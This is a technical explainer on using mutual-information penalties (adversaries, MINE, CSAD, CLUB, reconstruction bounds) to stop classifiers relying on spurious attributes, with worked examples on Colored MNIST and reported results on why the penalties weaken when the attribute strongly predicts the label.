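# Mutual information penalties against shortcut features, and why they fail when the spurious attribute strongly predicts the label

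## Shortcuts, spurious attributes and what independence means

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to rely on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not in the data people later use it on. Coloured digits are the standard illustration. Suppose someone prints a large set of handwritten digits in ten colours, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and trains a neural network to name the digit. The network can score almost perfectly by using the colour and ignoring the shape. A network that does this fails on digits in random colours because it never learned to recognise their shapes.

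Similar failures occur outside toy data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists pneumonia classifiers that relied on hospital identifiers, image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags, and a model of sheet-metal quality that relied on production speed instead of the forces applied. One family of remedies adds a penalty to the training objective. The penalty measures how much information the network's internal features carry about the unwanted attribute, and training reduces that amount. When the attribute predicts the label very well, removing information about the attribute can also remove information about the label, and experimental results differ on how much the penalty still helps.

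### Colored MNIST and the basic terms

The coloured digits come from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, assigned each of the ten digits its own mean colour. For each training image, they drew a colour from a normal distribution around the digit's mean. For each test image, they drew it around one of the ten means picked at random, so colour was independent of the digit. When the variance of the distribution is small, the ten colour distributions barely overlap, and colour predicts the digit almost perfectly in the training images. Kim and colleagues varied the variance from 0.02 to 0.05. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, extended the range down to zero.

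Other researchers instead vary the share of training images whose colour matches their digit. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained ordinary networks at four such shares and tested them on digits whose colours were unrelated to their class. Accuracy was 77.6 per cent when 95 per cent of the training images matched, 62.3 per cent at 98, 50.3 per cent at 99 and 35.3 per cent at 99.5. Training on digits with unrelated colours gave 96.4 per cent. Much of the loss therefore occurs in the last few percentage points, where very few training images contradict the colour rule.

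The model should predict the label Y, here the digit, from an input image X without relying on the spurious attribute A, here the colour. The first part of the network, the encoder, computes a set of features from X called the representation Z, and a final layer, the classifier head, turns Z into a prediction. The core feature is the part of the input that determines the label in every setting, which for digits is shape. In an aligned sample, the attribute is one that usually occurs with the correct label, as with a 7 in the usual colour of 7s. In a conflicting sample, the attribute usually occurs with a different label.

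Whether an attribute is spurious depends on what the model is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the example of sorting photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The background is spurious when the task is to recognise the bird, but it would be a good feature for recognising the habitat. The correlation may exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time on water, or it may be an accident of data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature. A correlation of any strength can be spurious, even a perfect one. The survey uses the word "shortcut" only when a model actually bases its decisions on such a correlation.

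Models do not always rely on a spurious attribute. Nam and colleagues also swapped the roles, training the network to name the colour with the digit as the spurious attribute. Accuracy fell only from 100 per cent to 99.97 per cent. They concluded that a spurious attribute does harm only when it is easier to learn than the label. Colour is easier to learn than shape, and ordinary training does not discourage its use because the loss depends only on whether the predicted label is right.

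### A two-class running example

The arithmetic is simpler with two classes and two colours than with ten classes and continuous colours. Let the label Y be 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and let the attribute A be 0 for red and 1 for green. Half of the images are in each class, and half are in each colour. The agreement rate q is the share of training images in which A equals Y. At q = 0.95, a training set of 10,000 images contains 4,750 red low digits, 4,750 green high digits, and 500 conflicting images, of which 250 are green low digits and 250 are red high digits. At q = 0.5, colour and class are unrelated. At q = 1, there are no conflicting images, so nothing in the training data distinguishes a rule about shape from a rule about colour.

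*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) used the same two classes and colours as the running example, and reversed the colour correlation at test time. Unlike the running example, it also added noise to the labels, so even an ideal shape-based classifier reaches only 75 per cent accuracy. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) replaced the images with two input bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In one of its test cases, with the colour correlation flipped, the ordinarily trained predictor is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

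Müller and Berens (2026) give a medical example in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They used chest radiographs, with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as the label and the patient's sex as the attribute. They subsampled the data so that both were roughly balanced and 95 per cent of the images fell into the two matching combinations, as in the running example at q = 0.95.

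Their evaluation used two kinds of specially built test set. In a balanced test set, attribute and label are unrelated. In an inverted test set, the training correlation is reversed, so that 95 per cent of the samples belong to the combinations that were rare in training. In the running example, a classifier that uses only colour is right on 95 per cent of the training images, 50 per cent of a balanced test set and 5 per cent of an inverted one, while a classifier that uses only shape gets the same score on all three.

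Real networks fall in between. With ordinary training, Müller and Berens's radiograph classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 79 on the balanced set and 46 on the inverted set, where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking of patients. A network that used only the patient's sex would have scored about 50 and 5. This one had therefore learned something about the disease but also relied on the shortcut, and it would have looked tolerable if tested only on the balanced set.

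Some papers test only on conflicting samples. Others divide the data into groups, one for each combination of attribute and label, and report the accuracy of the worst group. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy, and defines perfect spurious correlation as the case where some groups have no training samples.

### Entropy, mutual information and correlation strength

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a label Y with probabilities p(y), it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measured in bits because the logarithm is base 2. Two equally likely classes give −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If nine images in ten belonged to the same class, the entropy would drop to 0.469 bits, because guessing that class would usually be right.

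Conditional entropy, H(Y|A), is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. If q = 0.95, a green image has a 95 per cent chance of being a high digit and a 5 per cent chance of being a low one, which leaves −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits of uncertainty. A red image leaves the same amount, so H(Y|A) = 0.286 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between these two entropies, I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A). Here it is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits, so knowing the colour removes about seven tenths of the uncertainty about the class. The measure is symmetric, so the class gives the same amount of information about the colour. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and unlike an ordinary correlation coefficient, it also detects non-linear dependence.

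Mutual information also has a conditional form, I(Z;A|Y), which measures the dependence between Z and A that remains when Y is held fixed, averaged over the values of Y. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, illustrate it with a well-known correlation. Countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head, but national wealth accounts for much of the link, so the mutual information between chocolate and laureates shrinks once wealth is held fixed.

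The usual measure of correlation strength is the conditional entropy H(Y|A). A lower value means the attribute predicts the label better, so the correlation is stronger. The correlation is perfect when H(Y|A) = 0. The values in the running example are as follows.

| Agreement rate q | Conflicting images per 10,000 | Label entropy given the attribute (bits) | The same in nats | Mutual information of label and attribute (bits) |
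|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.286 | 0.199 | 0.714 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.919 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.989 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column in nats is there because some papers use natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Li and colleagues work in nats and report H(Y|A) = 0.69 for a balanced version of Adult, a census dataset with income as the label and sex as the attribute. This is a full bit, so sex provides no information about income in that version.

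H(Y|A) can also mislead when compared across datasets with different class proportions. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Li and colleagues report H(Y|A) = 0.36 nats with blond hair as the label and sex as the attribute. That is about half the Adult figure, mainly because blond hair is rare in CelebA rather than because the correlation is strong. By their statistics, about 2 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women have blond hair, or roughly 15 per cent of everyone, so the label's entropy is only about 0.42 nats to begin with. Learning a person's sex therefore removes only some 0.06 nats of uncertainty. H(Y|A) is a fair measure of correlation strength within one dataset, or between datasets whose labels are equally balanced.

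### The penalised objective

With these quantities in hand, the remedy fits on one line. Train the network to minimise

task loss + λ · I(Z;A)

where the task loss is the ordinary classification loss and the number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Kim and colleagues proposed this form for colour and similar attributes. Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, arrive at it from a stricter starting point. They ask for the lowest task loss subject to the constraint I(Z;A) = 0, and then replace the constraint with a weighted term, since a weighted term is easier to optimise. Because I(Z;A) covers all the training data at once, without regard to class, this is a marginal penalty.

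The classifier head sees only Z, and no computation on Z can produce information about colour that Z lacks. If Z carries no information about colour, the predictions therefore cannot use colour. The mutual information can be written as I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z). The data fix H(A), so lowering the mutual information means raising H(A|Z), the uncertainty about colour that remains once Z is known. In the running example, a representation that copies the colour has I(Z;A) = 1 bit, the maximum. A representation that is the same for every image has I(Z;A) = 0 but is useless for the task, an outcome the task loss is meant to prevent.

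Mutual information can also help detect shortcuts. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) track I(X;Z), the amount of information the representation retains about the whole input. They added a white patch to the even digits of MNIST and found that I(X;Z) first rose during training, then fell sharply once the network relied on the patch. I(X;Z) is a different quantity from I(Z;A), and lowering it would not remove the shortcut, since a network that keeps only the patch has a very low I(X;Z).

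The intuition behind the penalty is incomplete because training measures I(Z;A) on data in which colour and class are correlated. Someone who knows that an image shows a high digit can guess that it is green and be right 95% of the time. A representation of shape therefore carries information about colour, even if the encoder used no colour values to compute it.

### Four meanings of "independent of the attribute"

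The gap arises because several different conditions are called "independence". The ideal classifier helps distinguish them. In the running example, it uses only shape and always outputs the correct label, so Z = Y. It should satisfy any sensible definition of independence from colour.

The most literal condition is **invariance**, which requires that the encoder's output Z does not depend on the attribute. If an image is repainted from red to green and nothing else changes, Z stays the same. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a predictor f as counterfactually invariant if f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′, where X(a) is the input as it would have been with the attribute set to a. The ideal classifier meets this condition, since a repainted 7 is still a 7. Ordinary datasets seldom contain the same image in both colours,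 so the condition is hard to check or enforce directly.

**Marginal independence** requires Z to be statistically independent of A across the training data, that is, I(Z;A) = 0. The marginal penalty pushes Z towards this condition, but the ideal classifier violates it whenever Y and A are correlated. At q = 0.95, the ideal classifier outputs 1 for 95 per cent of green images and 5 per cent of red ones. Its I(Z;A) equals I(Y;A), which is 0.714 bits at q = 0.95 and 0.919 bits at q = 0.99, so its penalty grows as the correlation gets stronger.

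Fairness researchers call the same condition, applied to predictions, demographic parity. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro objected that it rules out the perfect predictor when the outcome and the protected attribute are correlated. A later survey, *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), repeats the objection. Funke and colleagues make the equivalent point about representations, that no encoder can place two correlated factors in independent parts of Z, even when both factors are fully labelled in the training data. Li and colleagues give H(Y|A) as the upper bound on the information a marginally independent representation can contain about the label.

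**Independence within each class** requires Z and A to be independent among the low digits, and separately among the high digits, so that I(Z;A|Y) = 0. Hardt and colleagues call the version for predictions equalized odds, and proposed it as a replacement for demographic parity. The ideal classifier satisfies this condition at every value of q because its output is constant within each class (always 1 among the high digits, for example) and so cannot vary with colour there. Conditional penalties build on this condition.

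**Independence in balanced data.** One can also require Z and A to be independent in a population where the attribute and the label are unrelated, even if they are related in the training data. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, call this population the unconfounded distribution and imitate it by weighting each training sample by P(y)P(a)/P(y,a). In the running example at q = 0.95, an aligned image gets the weight 0.25/0.475, about 0.53, and a conflicting image gets 0.25/0.025 = 10. The ideal classifier meets this requirement because Y is independent of A in such data.

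Makar and colleagues also justify targeting this population when the label affects the image only through the core feature and the image reveals that feature completely. They prove that, in this setting, the best predictor for the unconfounded distribution uses only the core feature, and its expected loss stays the same however the correlation between attribute and label changes. The weights require every combination of attribute and label to occur in the training data, a condition that fails at q = 1 because there are no conflicting images.

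Two other representations help show how far the conditions differ. One copies the colour, Z = A. The other records only whether colour and class match, with Z = 1 for aligned images and Z = 0 for conflicting ones. The table gives the outcome for all three representations at q = 0.95, and the remaining mutual information where a statistical condition fails.

| Condition | Z is the label | Z is the colour | Z records whether they match |
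|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance to repainting | holds | fails | fails |
| Marginal independence in training data | fails (0.714 bits) | fails (1 bit) | holds |
| Independence within each class | holds | fails (0.286 bits) | fails (0.286 bits) |
| Independence in balanced data | holds | fails (1 bit) | holds |

The encoder in the last column has to read the colour to know whether it matches the class. Yet 95 per cent of red images match and so do 95 per cent of green ones, so the result carries no information about colour, and I(Z;A) = 0. (It carries no information about the label either.) A mutual information of zero therefore does not prove that the encoder ignores the attribute. Veitch and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Under the right assumptions, an invariant predictor must satisfy the statistical conditions, but a predictor can satisfy them without being invariant.

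Marginal independence is sometimes the right target. Veitch and colleagues show that the kind of independence an invariant predictor needs depends on how the data came about. When the label gives rise to the input, as when somebody decides to write a 7 and then writes it, the predictor must be independent of the attribute within each class. In their other example, the task is to predict how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, and the attribute is the sentiment of the text. Here the input comes first and the label follows. If people who review books are cheerful, and book reviews also collect more votes, an invariant predictor must be marginally independent of sentiment.

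This does not contradict the test on Z = Y, because in the review example the kind of product also affects the votes, and the part of the text that sentiment does not affect does not determine the label. Veitch and colleagues add that marginal and within-class independence are generally incompatible, and that enforcing the wrong one may discard more information than necessary or fail to produce invariance. Coloured digits belong with the cases where the label comes first. The chest radiographs do too, on the natural reading, since fluid around the lungs changes the image and not the other way round.

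## Explicit penalties that estimate mutual information during training

The term λ · I(Z;A) is hard to compute. In the two-class example, Z took only two values, so it was enough to count how often each value occurred with each colour. A real representation is a list of dozens or hundreds of real numbers, and practically no two images have the same list, so counting no longer works. In the formula I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z), the problem is H(A|Z). It depends on P(A|Z), the probability of each colour given every possible list, but the training data contain only one colour per list.

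Mutual information is harder to estimate during training. The encoder changes at every step, so an estimate from a few steps ago is out of date. Gradient descent also requires knowing how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty. Older estimators sort values into bins or measure distances between neighbouring points. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) reports that these estimators become unreliable as the number of dimensions grows, and that their gradients are difficult to calculate. Explicit methods therefore train a second network alongside the classifier and compute the estimate from its output.

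### The adversary and gradient reversal

The simplest second network predicts the attribute. This adversary receives Z and outputs a probability r(a|z) for each attribute value. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log r(a|z) over the training samples, where a is the true attribute. The loss splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(A|Z) + average KL divergence of r(A|Z) from P(A|Z)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(A|Z), which gives

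I(Z;A) ≥ H(A) − cross-entropy

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the mutual information, and it equals the true value when the adversary outputs exactly P(A|Z). *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) bases its training penalty on this bound.

In the running example with q = 0.95 and a representation Z that equals the label, the attribute's entropy is 1 bit and the true mutual information is 0.714 bits. An adversary that gives the matching colour a probability of 95 per cent has a cross-entropy of 0.286 bits, so the bound is exact. If it gives the matching colour only 80 per cent, its cross-entropy rises to 0.422 bits and the bound drops to 0.578 bits. If it outputs 50 per cent for every image, the bound is zero, although Z is the same in all three cases.

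To lower the penalty, the encoder has to change in ways that raise the adversary's loss, while the adversary is trained to reduce that loss. A gradient reversal layer between the two allows both updates in a single pass. It leaves Z unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient going to the encoder by −λ, which reverses the direction of the encoder's update but not the adversary's. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the layer for a related problem, in which the attribute is the domain an image comes from, such as one of two datasets.

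Kim and colleagues combined gradient reversal with a second term. To obtain colour labels for the digits, they shrank each image by a factor of four and rounded its colour values to eight levels. Their objective is

task loss − λ · entropy of the adversary's output − μ · adversary's cross-entropy

The encoder and the classifier head minimise this sum. The entropy term pushes the encoder towards features for which the adversary spreads its probability evenly over the colours. The cross-entropy term is adversarial because the adversary's training pushes it in the opposite direction.

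Kim and colleagues compared the parts of their method by training on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, then testing on dark dogs and bright cats. Ordinary training reached 75.0 per cent accuracy, helped by pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 83.6 per cent with gradient reversal alone, 88.5 per cent with the entropy term and adversarial training but no reversal layer, and 90.3 per cent with the full method.

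Kim and colleagues also write that, during training on such data, the classifier first learns to use the colour, the adversary then learns to predict it, and the encoder gradually removes it from the features. By the end the adversary predicts the colour badly, which they attribute to its absence from the features rather than to a failure in training the adversary. That explanation is plausible for their digits, since the classifier's mistakes stopped correlating with the colour of the test images, but it does not hold for every adversary whose accuracy falls to chance.

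### MINE and alternating training

Mutual information can also be defined without reference to prediction, as the KL divergence between the joint distribution of Z and A and the product of their marginals. A sample from the joint distribution pairs an image's representation Z with that image's own attribute A, while a sample from the product pairs Z with the attribute of an image picked at random. If Z and A are independent, the two distributions are the same and the divergence is zero.

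*MINE* (2018), short for Mutual Information Neural Estimation, turns this definition into something a network can learn. It uses a formula due to Donsker and Varadhan:

I(Z;A) ≥ E_joint[T(z,a)] − log E_product[exp T(z,a)]

Here T is a function that assigns a number to each pair, and E stands for an average. MINE implements T as a neural network, called the statistics network, and trains it to maximize the right-hand side. The best T is the logarithm of how many times more common a pair is in the joint distribution than in the product distribution. Adding a constant to T doesn't change the right-hand side.

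In the same example, with Z equal to the label and q = 0.95, matching pairs make up 95 per cent of the true pairs and 50 per cent of the random ones, a ratio of 1.9. For non-matching pairs the ratio is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The best T is therefore ln 1.9 = 0.642 for a match and ln 0.1 = −2.303 otherwise. The first average is 0.95 × 0.642 − 0.05 × 2.303 = 0.495, and the second term is log(0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = log 1 = 0. The result is 0.495 nats, or 0.714 bits, which is the correct value.

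Ragonesi and colleagues put this estimator inside the training loop. For the coloured digits, each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of images, compute Z for each, and pair it with the image's own colour. Shuffle the colours within the batch to produce the random pairs.
2. Update the statistics network to raise the MINE value. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there have been 80 such updates.
3. Draw a new batch. Update the encoder to lower the task loss plus λ times the MINE value, and update the classifier head to lower the task loss alone.

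Step 2 uses many updates because every change to the encoder makes the previous estimate out of date. Ragonesi and colleagues present these updates as an advantage over adversarial training. They argue that an adversary trained to its optimum at every step would leave the encoder with gradients close to zero. They say MINE does not compete with the encoder, so it can be trained to convergence each time without this problem.

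The difference is smaller than this suggests, because their objective minimises over the encoder the same quantity that it maximises over the statistics network, as adversarial training does. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, also take the opposite view of adversaries. They suggest that training an adversary for longer should help, because its gradient gets closer to that of the best possible adversary. MINE isn't guaranteed to converge either. According to *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (2025), fitting a deep statistics network is a non-convex problem, so training can stop short of the maximum. Ragonesi and colleagues used a fixed number of updates, 80 for digits and 40 for faces.

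They also report that MINE was more stable with low-dimensional representations, discrete attribute labels, large batches and plain gradient descent instead of Adam. They limited the size of the penalty's gradient because mutual information has no upper limit in general, so the penalty could otherwise outweigh the task loss. Even so, training became less stable as λ increased.

Validation data usually have the same correlation as the training data, so choosing λ by validation accuracy favours a model that uses the shortcut. Ragonesi and colleagues instead choose the highest λ at which the network still fits the training data and the estimated mutual information falls. In their digit experiments, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1 lowered the estimate and raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits.

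A representation that determines every training label must contain at least I(Y;A) bits of information about the attribute, which is 0.714 bits in the running example at q = 0.95. An estimate close to zero is therefore wrong if the network still gets every training label right.

### Comparing features across samples

MINE, as Ragonesi and colleagues use it, pairs an image's features with that image's attribute label. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*, argue that even if the features of a red zero no longer depend on the label "red", they may still be related to the pinks and dark reds of other images. Their method, cross-sample adversarial debiasing (CSAD), compares features with other features instead of with labels.

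CSAD splits the encoder's output into two branches. One produces target features for predicting the label, and the other produces bias features for predicting the attribute. An estimator network M then gives a score to each combination of target features from image i and bias features from image j. A pair counts as positive if the two images have similar attributes, even if they are different images. For the coloured digits, "similar" means that the colours differ by at most 1 in each of the red, green and blue channels. All other pairs are negative. The estimator maximises

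−log(1 + E_positive[exp(−M)]) − log(1 + E_negative[exp(M)])

This quantity rises towards 0 as positive pairs score higher and negative pairs score lower. If the scores cannot separate the two kinds of pair at all, the best achievable value is −2 ln 2, about −1.39. The quantity therefore ranks degrees of dependence but does not measure information in bits. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is a lower bound on an existing estimate based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions.

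The score M has two parts. The first is the cosine similarity between the target features and the bias features, after each has passed through a small network. For the second, the method builds two graphs within each batch, one linking images with similar target features and the other linking images with similar bias features, and checks whether an image has the same neighbours in both. If it does, its neighbours in the target-feature graph reveal its colour.

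Each training round first updates the encoder and the target branch to predict the label. It then updates the bias branch ten times with the encoder fixed, followed by ten updates of M. Finally, it updates only the encoder to lower the estimated dependence. The bias branch and M are needed only during training, so they add no computation when the finished classifier runs.

### Results on Colored MNIST

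All three papers used the same seven colour variances, from 0.020 to 0.050 in steps of 0.005. The table shows percentage accuracy on randomly coloured digits, ordered from the strongest colour cue to the weakest.

| Colour variance | Ordinary training | Kim and colleagues (adversary) | Ragonesi and colleagues (MINE) | Zhu and colleagues (CSAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 47.6 | 81.8 | 86.4 | 94.3 |
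| 0.025 | 54.2 | 88.2 | 92.5 | 96.1 |
| 0.030 | 66.4 | 91.1 | 95.9 | 97.0 |
| 0.035 | 72.0 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| 0.040 | 78.5 | 93.6 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| 0.045 | 83.8 | 95.4 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| 0.050 | 87.0 | 95.5 | 98.2 | 98.5 |

The gain over ordinary training is large at every variance and largest at the lowest, where it ranges from 34 to 47 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also trained a network on greyscale versions of the digits, which removes most of the colour information. Their method did about as well as that network and usually slightly better, so the penalties worked as intended on these data.

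The ranking of the three methods is less certain. Zhu and colleagues copied the other methods' figures from the earlier papers, and the experiments used different network designs and colour encodings. Ragonesi and colleagues averaged three runs and report a standard deviation of 5.2 points at the lowest variance, more than their 4.6-point lead over the adversary. They also call the seven numbers standard deviations, whereas Kim and colleagues call them variances.

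Zhu and colleagues' ablations give better evidence of why CSAD did well. At variance 0.020, the two-branch design with a standard Jensen–Shannon estimator scored 89.6 per cent. Switching to the cross-sample estimator raised the score to 93.3, and adding the neighbourhood comparison raised it to 94.3. At 0.050, the same three versions scored between 98.0 and 98.5, so the choice of estimator made little difference.

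Gains were smaller on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict gender and age was the spurious attribute. The training set contained only women under 30 and men aged 40 or over, and the test set reversed the pattern. Ordinary training scored 59.9 per cent, the adversary 68.0, MINE 68.4 and CSAD 70.4. Ragonesi and colleagues used only 2,000 training images, because with the full set their ordinary network did much better than the published baseline. Kim and colleagues suggest that age and gender are harder to separate than colour and shape, so removing one can also remove features useful for the other.

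None of the three papers tested the variances below 0.02 at which Li and colleagues later looked for the methods' breaking points.

### Lower bounds and information that remains

The adversary and MINE both give lower bounds on mutual information, and a lower bound can fall during training while the true value stays high. Reducing an upper bound would force the true value down once the bound was low enough. The encoder can raise an adversary's loss by removing the attribute from Z, or by rearranging Z so that the adversary, with its current weights, no longer predicts the attribute, and the penalty is the same in both cases.

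A direct way to tell them apart is to freeze the encoder after training and train a new classifier, or probe, to predict the attribute from Z. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did this with tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. The tasks included predicting whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis and whether it mentioned another user. The attributes were the author's race, gender and age, with race inferred from location and language. The data were balanced, so the label gave no information about the attribute and guessing was right half the time.

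With the emoji task and race as the attribute, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 per cent after 50 rounds of training, as if no information about race remained. A new probe with the same architecture reached 56.0 per cent when trained and tested on the same data, and 59.7 per cent on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The pattern held for every combination of task and attribute tested.

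| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy without an adversary | Probe accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training eliminated more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing for the emoji task, but only about a sixth for gender. The remaining information looks modest when measured in bits. With a balanced two-valued attribute, 63.1 per cent accuracy implies at least 0.05 bits of mutual information out of a possible 1, though a better probe might find more.

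Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. Making it larger helped with only some attributes. Increasing its weight helped in some cases, but at the highest setting the emoji classifier did no better than chance. Using five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy on race to 54.8 per cent in the emoji task, but with ten the network failed to learn the task. No setting removed the attribute completely. Probes also succeeded on held-out portions of the training tweets, so overfitting to those tweets alone does not explain the failure.

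Elazar and Goldberg repeated the emoji experiment with correlated data, where one group wrote 80 per cent of the positive tweets and 20 per cent of the negative ones. A probe trained on this data could guess the group from the sentiment, so they trained and tested the probe on balanced data, where sentiment doesn't help. Its accuracy was 73.5 per cent without an adversary, 60.6 with one and 58.6 with five. Larger adversaries worked less well, with probe accuracies between 63.8 and 69.4 per cent.

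A successful probe shows that information about the attribute remains in Z, but not that the classifier head uses it. Accuracy on randomly coloured digits tests shortcut learning more directly, and the methods above did well on it. However, the probe results show that the adversary's own accuracy is not evidence that the attribute is gone.

### Upper bounds

An upper bound would avoid the problem, at least in principle. Cheng and colleagues propose one called the Contrastive Log-ratio Upper Bound (CLUB):

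I(Z;A) ≤ E_joint[log p(a|z)] − E_product[log p(a|z)]

The upper bound compares how well Z predicts the attribute of its own image with how well it predicts the attribute of a random image. The difference between the bound and the true mutual information is the average over a of log p(a) − E_z[log p(a|z)]. This difference cannot be negative, because p(a) is the average of p(a|z) over z, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). It is zero exactly when Z and A are independent.

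CLUB can be very loose when dependence is strong. In the running example with Z equal to the label and q = 0.95, the first term is −0.286 bits and the second is ½ log₂ 0.95 + ½ log₂ 0.05 = −2.198 bits. The bound is therefore 1.912 bits, although the true value is 0.714 bits and mutual information with a two-colour attribute cannot exceed 1 bit. At q = 0.99 the bound rises to 3.25 bits. The penalty is still minimised at independence.

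The formula also requires p(a|z), which is unknown. Cheng and colleagues replace it with a trained network, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. They prove that it still is one if the network's predictions fit the true pairs better than they fit random ones. Otherwise, the estimate's error is no larger than the network's own error, measured as a KL divergence. When A is a class label, this network is the same kind of attribute predictor as the adversary and can fail in the same way. If it outputs 50 per cent for every image, the two terms cancel and the estimate is zero, however much information about colour Z contains.

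In simulations with a known true value, the lower bounds mostly came out too low and CLUB too high, as the theory predicts. Cheng and colleagues also tested the estimators as penalties in domain adaptation, where a network trained on one set of images has to work on another. For the transfer from MNIST to MNIST-M, a harder version of the digits, training without adaptation scored 59.9 per cent. MINE raised this to 88.4 per cent and CLUB to 93.7. Two older upper bounds reached only about 76, and MINE also beat them in most of the other transfers. One of the two was so numerically unstable that training failed on the hardest transfer. An upper bound is evidently not enough if it is inaccurate or hard to optimise.

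Moyer and colleagues derive a different upper bound that needs no attribute predictor. The encoder computes Z from the input X alone, so the attribute affects Z only through X. This allows the rearrangement

I(Z;A) = I(Z;X) + H(X|Z,A) − H(X|A)

The last term depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. The middle term is the uncertainty about the input that remains when both Z and A are known. Moyer and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and A together, and its reconstruction loss can never be lower than that uncertainty. Replacing the middle term with the loss therefore gives an upper bound:

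I(Z;A) ≤ I(Z;X) + reconstruction loss − H(X|A)

Training now compresses Z as far as possible while keeping enough information to reconstruct the input from Z and the attribute A together. With coloured digits, A already gives the decoder the colour. Storing the colour in Z as well would increase I(Z;X) without improving the reconstruction, so training tends to remove it from Z.

The method estimates I(Z;X) by having the encoder output a normal distribution for each input, instead of a single vector, and comparing these distributions pair by pair. The result is approximate, so the bound is not exact in practice. Because H(X|A) is unknown, the loss does not measure how many bits of information about the attribute remain. Ragonesi and colleagues also object that having to train a decoder may make the approach hard to scale to large image networks.

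Moyer and colleagues tested their method with new probes on the Adult census data, predicting income with gender as the attribute. Always guessing the larger gender group would be 67.5 per cent accurate. A probe predicted gender with 88.8 per cent accuracy from the features of an adversarially trained encoder and 77.6 per cent from those of Moyer and colleagues' encoder, while income accuracy was similar (83.1 and 84.2 per cent, respectively). As in the Twitter experiments, the adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted the attribute poorly, while the new one predicted it well. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the better results published for the adversarial method, and they acknowledge that their probe may have been stronger than the one its developers used. The probe on their own encoder was still ten points more accurate than guessing, so the upper bound reduced the leakage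 of gender information but did not eliminate it.

### How accurate the estimators are

According to *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022), MINE is guaranteed to be a lower bound on mutual information only when the sample is very large. On a finite batch, it can also overestimate. The same paper cites an error bound for networks with one hidden layer, which shrinks with more neurons and samples and grows with the number of dimensions. This fits Ragonesi and colleagues' preference for small representations and large batches.

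In *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, Song and Ermon (2019) prove that under some conditions MINE's variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. They also find that existing estimators fail basic consistency checks, such as whether the mutual information of two independent pairs of variables equals the sum of the pairs' individual values. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester (2018) proves that if a lower bound estimated from N samples holds with high confidence for every distribution, it cannot exceed the order of ln N.

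These limits matter less for shortcut attributes with only a few values. A two-valued attribute has at most 0.69 nats of entropy and a ten-valued one at most 2.3, while ln N is 4.9 for a batch of 128. The limits could matter for a finely graded attribute, such as an exact colour.

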